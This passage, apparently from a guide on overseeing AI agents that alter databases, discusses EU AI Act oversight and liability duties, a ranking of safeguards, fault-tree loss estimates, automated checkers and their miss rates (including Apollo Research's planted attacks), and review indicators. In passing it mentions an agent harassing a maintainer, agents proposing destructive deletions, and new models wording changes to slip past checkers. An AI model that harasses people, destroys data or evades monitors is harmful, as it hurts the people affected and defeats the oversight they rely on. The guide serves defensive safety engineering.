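The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between providers and deployers. A provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A deployer, which uses the system in its work, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

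These duties largely overlap with Passi and Singh's four conditions. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. An agent that maintains a database of appointments probably falls outside both groups, so the company may never have to comply, but it could still use the duties as a checklist.

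When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because the second student helped so little in Skitka's pairs.

The AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of defective software without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lost data counts as damage, but data used for professional purposes is excluded, so a clinic could not claim for the loss of its appointment book. It would have to rely on its contract with the company or on national law.

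The US Congress has passed no comparable law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news outlet Transformer. A maintainer whom an agent harassed would clearly be a third party. It is less clear whether the clinics would be, because they are customers of the company that chose to use the agent, and much would depend on the final wording. Even if the draft passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

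### Who should pay

Much of the argument about liability concerns who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, an approach that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose that each loss of data costs the company's customers $1 million. With 0.25 losses expected a year, separate credentials would save them about $200,000 a year. Only the company can make that change, and the best argument for making deployers liable is that it has a much stronger reason to do so if it has to compensate its customers. Deployers also choose the agent's permissions, the backup and the supervisor's workload, and they know what the data is worth.

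A deployer can't retrain the model. If a thousand similar companies used the same agent and the developer could halve its rate of destructive proposals, that would prevent about 125 losses a year. Customers might buy a safer agent if they could recognise one, but fifteen weeks of the invented company's log is too short a record to distinguish 2 destructive proposals a year from 29. Liability would give the developer a reason to reduce a risk that its customers can barely measure. However, the developer doesn't know which customers keep their only backup behind a shared password. If it had to pay for every loss, it would raise its prices for everybody, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones.

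Making individual supervisors liable gives them a direct reason to pay attention. It also seems fair when somebody ignores a plain duty, for example by knowingly giving the agent a forbidden password or watching television when they should be reviewing deletions. The case for liability is weak for ordinary misses. Few engineers could pay $1 million, and in Anthropic's experiment most people approved a dangerous command, so a miss is poor evidence of unusual carelessness. Supervisors who fear for their savings may also refuse necessary repairs or keep quiet about near misses, which the company needs to hear about.

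A reasonable arrangement would make the company compensate the clinic first and then let it recover money from the developer if the agent had a defect that the developer knew about or should have found. The supervisor would face discipline only for recklessness or a deliberate breach. The clinic would be paid without first having to work out whether the model, the checker or the backup was at fault. The company can do that much more easily because it holds the logs.

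## Choosing safeguards and checking the analysis

At the invented company, the expected losses come to 0.25 a year, or one every four years. Suppose its managers are willing to accept one loss in fifty years. They have to decide whether to pay first for better backups, a stricter checker or more of the supervisor's time.

### An order of preference

Workplace safety has a standard ranking for choices like this. *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), puts removing a hazard first, followed by replacing it with something less harmful, engineering controls such as ventilation, rules and training, and finally protective equipment. NIOSH uses this order because the higher-ranked measures work without much human interaction, whereas a mask protects only a worker who remembers to wear it.

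A similar ranking for AI agents would look like this:

| Safeguard | At the company | Attention it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission | The agent can't delete customer records. | Somebody must notice if a later change restores the permission. |
| Make the action reversible | Deleted and overwritten records stay for 90 days in a hidden copy that the agent can't empty. | Somebody must notice the loss within 90 days. |
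| Delay what can't be reversed | The database waits a day before it erases anything for good. | Somebody must notice the mistake within a day. |
| Separate the credentials | The agent's password doesn't open the backup. | Somebody must check each new password or token. |
| Add a checker | Software blocks changes that look destructive. | Somebody must maintain the rules and deal with false alarms. |
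| Ask a person | The supervisor answers an approval prompt. | The supervisor must examine every change. |

A checker or a supervisor can stop a destructive change only if they recognise it when the agent proposes it, and some of these changes look harmless to both. The other safeguards can limit the damage even if both miss it.

The order in the middle of the table is debatable. Separate credentials need less attention than a delay, which helps only if someone learns of the mistake in time. The company should separate the credentials first anyway, because this alone cuts the expected losses by a factor of nearly five.

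### When to break the order

Removing one of the agent's permissions can increase unwanted changes if the work moves somewhere with fewer checks. Clean-up jobs make up 2,000 of the agent's 10,000 changes a year and produce six of its ten destructive proposals. About 10% of these get past both the checker and the supervisor, so clean-up causes roughly 0.6 unwanted deletions a year. Suppose the company gives these jobs to engineers, who type commands straight into the database with no checker. Even if they make a destructive mistake only once in 1,000 changes, a third as often as the agent, they will cause two unwanted deletions a year. The company should leave the jobs with the agent until the engineers' commands go through the checker too.

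Expense and delay can also justify a different order. An older NIOSH page, also called *Hierarchy of Controls*, says that removing a hazard may be cheap while a process is still being designed but tends to be the hardest change to make to an existing one. Rebuilding the company's database tools could take months, so it makes sense to install a checker in the meantime, provided somebody is responsible for the rebuild and it has a deadline.

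A safeguard also has to be tolerable to work with, or users may switch it off. Anthropic describes running Claude Code in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### Meeting the target

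With separate credentials, the company would expect one loss in 19 years, which still falls short of its target. The next table shows the effect of two further changes, assuming that the hidden copy would reduce failed restorations from 5% to 1% and that a supervisor who could see the affected records would catch half of the destructive changes that the checker allows. The company would have to test both assumptions.

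| Added to separate credentials | Losses a year | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.052 | 19 years |
| Better review | 0.028 | 36 years |
| Hidden copy | 0.010 | 96 years |
| Both | 0.006 | 182 years |

The company should make both changes. The hidden copy alone appears to be enough, but the company's log is so short that the agent might really make 29 destructive proposals a year. At that rate, the company would expect one loss every 33 years with the hidden copy alone and one every 63 years with both changes. If the proposals come in groups, the true number could be as high as 50 a year, and the company would then miss its target even with both changes.

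### Where to spend human review

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two percentages can't establish it, because users can also reject a plan when they would prefer another approach, and most single commands are harmless.

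One plan can also lead to many commands. If a plan leads to 16 permission requests and each has an independent 3% chance of being refused, the chance that the user refuses at least one is 39% (1 − 0.97^16). People might therefore object equally often at both stages if objections are counted per job. The percentages also don't show how many dangerous plans and commands people approved. To compare attention directly, researchers could plant the same unwanted deletion in a plan for some users and in a single permission request for others.

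Better reasons to review plans are that there are fewer of them and that mistakes in them are easy to correct. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge which controls could have addressed the errors in their 95 failed runs. It judged that a task contract, which fixes the goal, the limits and the required evidence before work begins, would have addressed 67%. An independent judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored would have addressed 74%, and human review 33%. The model never rated human review as the most direct remedy. These judgements are based on recorded runs that involved no people, and nobody repeated the runs with the controls in place.

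Reviewing the plan isn't enough for the company's main problem, though, because "Remove the test accounts" is a good plan and the mistake is in the list of accounts. The supervisor should approve the plan for each clean-up job and then check the affected records before anything deletes or overwrites them.

This need not take more time, since examining the four or so deletions and overwrites a day would take about twenty minutes, the same as answering all 40 prompts at half a minute each. The other 36 would need only the checker's approval, and the supervisor could examine a few at random each week to see what the checker is letting through.

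### How much review other organisations use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Wang and colleagues cite the results for those 86. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation methods, and 74% of them chose human evaluation. That figure is easy to misread because respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose a language model as judge.

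The survey shows that people commonly check agents' work, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch. The answers date from 2025, and many came through the researchers' professional networks. Agents probably run for longer now, since Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave Claude Code working for hours.

The researchers' interviews with 20 teams are more useful for choosing safeguards. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the production system. Other teams test an agent's changes in an isolated environment first, or give the agent the same permissions as the user it works for. Two teams have a language model score its confidence in each answer, and experts then review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the others. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make agents reliable mainly by restricting what they can do, which fits the order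 of preference above.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human review different agents would need. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level, and a person would review any answer with confidence below a chosen threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

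Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To show with 95% confidence that accuracy would reach 76%, the researchers had to send 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers to a person but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The overall accuracy is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the reviewers' success rate. For Sonnet 5, this gives 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

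No reviewer took part, so the 0.90 reviewer accuracy is an assumption. Chatrath and colleagues report that, for the agents to meet the target, reviewers would have to get at least 80.5% of GPT-5.4's referred cases right, and 67.7% of Sonnet 5's. Referred cases would be the ones on which the agent was least confident, so they may be hard for people too. A reviewer who approved every answer would leave accuracy at roughly 73%.

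The gap of ten percentage points is also less precise than it looks. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, so the researchers often had to send more cases to review than the target required. Two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate on the first half of the cases. Qwen's confidence was better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, yet 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's.

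The company shouldn't copy the use of confidence, since an agent that has mistaken a clinic for a test account may still be highly confident. It is safer to choose prompts by what a change can do. The company can copy the practice of choosing a review rule on one set of cases and testing it on another.

### Replacing prompts with a checker

There is a strong case for relying on a checker for routine changes. The checker caught many more dangerous commands than the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, and removing the supervisor from the company's fault tree barely changes the expected losses.

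A checker still creates work for people. Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's earlier tests the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would block about 40 harmless changes a year at the company, along with nine destructive ones, so roughly four in five blocks would be false alarms. If engineers respond by adding exceptions, the checker will gradually get weaker.

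Improving a checker can also introduce new gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The company should therefore keep every dangerous command it has tested and rerun them whenever the checker changes.

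Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes production changes makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few changes a day and has enough time and better evidence than the testers had. The company could drop the routine prompts and keep a careful review of deletions and overwrites. It could also stop the agent from emptying the hidden copy by using what Anthropic calls a hard deny, a rule that the checker enforces even if a user asks for the action.

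### Indicators that the controls still work

The company can't wait for data losses to tell it that a control has weakened. At 0.25 losses a year, it has a 78% chance of getting through a year without one. If the rate doubled, the chance would still be 61%. It needs measurements that change sooner:

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to intervention | In unannounced drills, the time until the agent can no longer act | It leaves out the time before the alert, which made up nearly all of the delay in the AI Security Institute's incident. |
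| Changes per reviewer | The number of changes a day that need a person, and the minutes available for each | The number can stay the same while the changes get larger. |
| Age of permission exceptions | The age, owner and expiry date of every exception | Automatic renewal makes old exceptions look new. |
| Catch rate on planted errors | The share of planted errors that the supervisor refuses, and the share of harmless changes refused | Fifty planted errors a year are too few to show monthly changes. |
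| Successful restorations | The results of regular practice | Engineers already know which records are missing. |

Managers should set a limit for each indicator in advance and decide what happens when it is crossed. For example, if more than six changes a day need careful review, the rest could wait until the next day.

Software makes some of these measurements easy. It takes about 300 successful restorations in a row to show that restorations fail less than 1% of the time, and a script that runs one every night could do this in ten months. Testing the checker on 1,000 different planted commands would measure its miss probability to within about two percentage points.

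Planting errors is a better way to check whether reviewers are careful than counting their clicks or keystrokes. When the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. A manager who measured activity might therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably identify careful reviewers either.

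### When to repeat the analysis

A new model is the most important reason to repeat the analysis, because it can change several numbers in the fault tree at once. It may propose destructive changes more or less often, and word them in ways that the checker misses more easily. Its summaries may be more persuasive to the supervisor. It may find a forgotten token that the old model never looked for. Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's abilities as a separate hazard.

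A better model can also disrupt a system built around an older one. Pan and colleagues found that some teams run old models alongside new ones for this reason. The company could do the same, and not let the new model delete anything until it has passed tests on copies of past jobs.

Other events that call for a new analysis are:

- a new tool, permission or source of data for the agent
- a different mix of jobs or customers
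- a change to the prompts, the checker's rules or the supervisor's workload
- an accident or near miss that the fault tree does not explain
- an indicator that crosses its limit

Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing records if only the target or the assumptions about reviewers change. They run the agent again if the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of case changes. By this rule, the company could switch to a target of one loss in a hundred years without new data, but it would need new data if it switched to a new model.

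### A checklist for judging someone else's analysis

A reader can find many serious weaknesses in an analysis without redoing it, and the supervisor's success rate is a good place to start. If an analyst assumed that the company's supervisor catches 99% of the destructive changes that the checker allows, the estimate for the present arrangement would improve from one loss in four years to one in about 380 years, even though nothing at the company had changed.

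| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the loss, and who suffers it? | The analyst lists only harm to the company, or "harm" in general. |
| Does the analysis include the people, the checker and the backup? | Somebody tested only the language model. |
| How did the analyst get the agent's failure rate? | The data come from an earlier model, or the analyst gives no number of actions and no range. |
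| Has anybody measured what the supervisor catches? | The analyst credits the supervisor with 99% success and cites no test. |
| Did anybody test the barriers on the same dangerous changes? | The analyst multiplies separate miss probabilities as if they were independent. |
| Can the agent reach the system without passing the barriers? | Nobody has listed the agent's credentials. |
| Can a halt take effect before the damage is done? | The analyst counts a halt as protection against a deletion that takes seconds. |
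| Who owns each control, and do they have the information and time it needs? | The owner is a department, or nobody. |
| Would the recommendation survive less favourable numbers? | The analyst gives one total and never varies the assumptions. |
| What would make the organisation repeat the analysis? | The report has no date, no model version and no list of triggers. |
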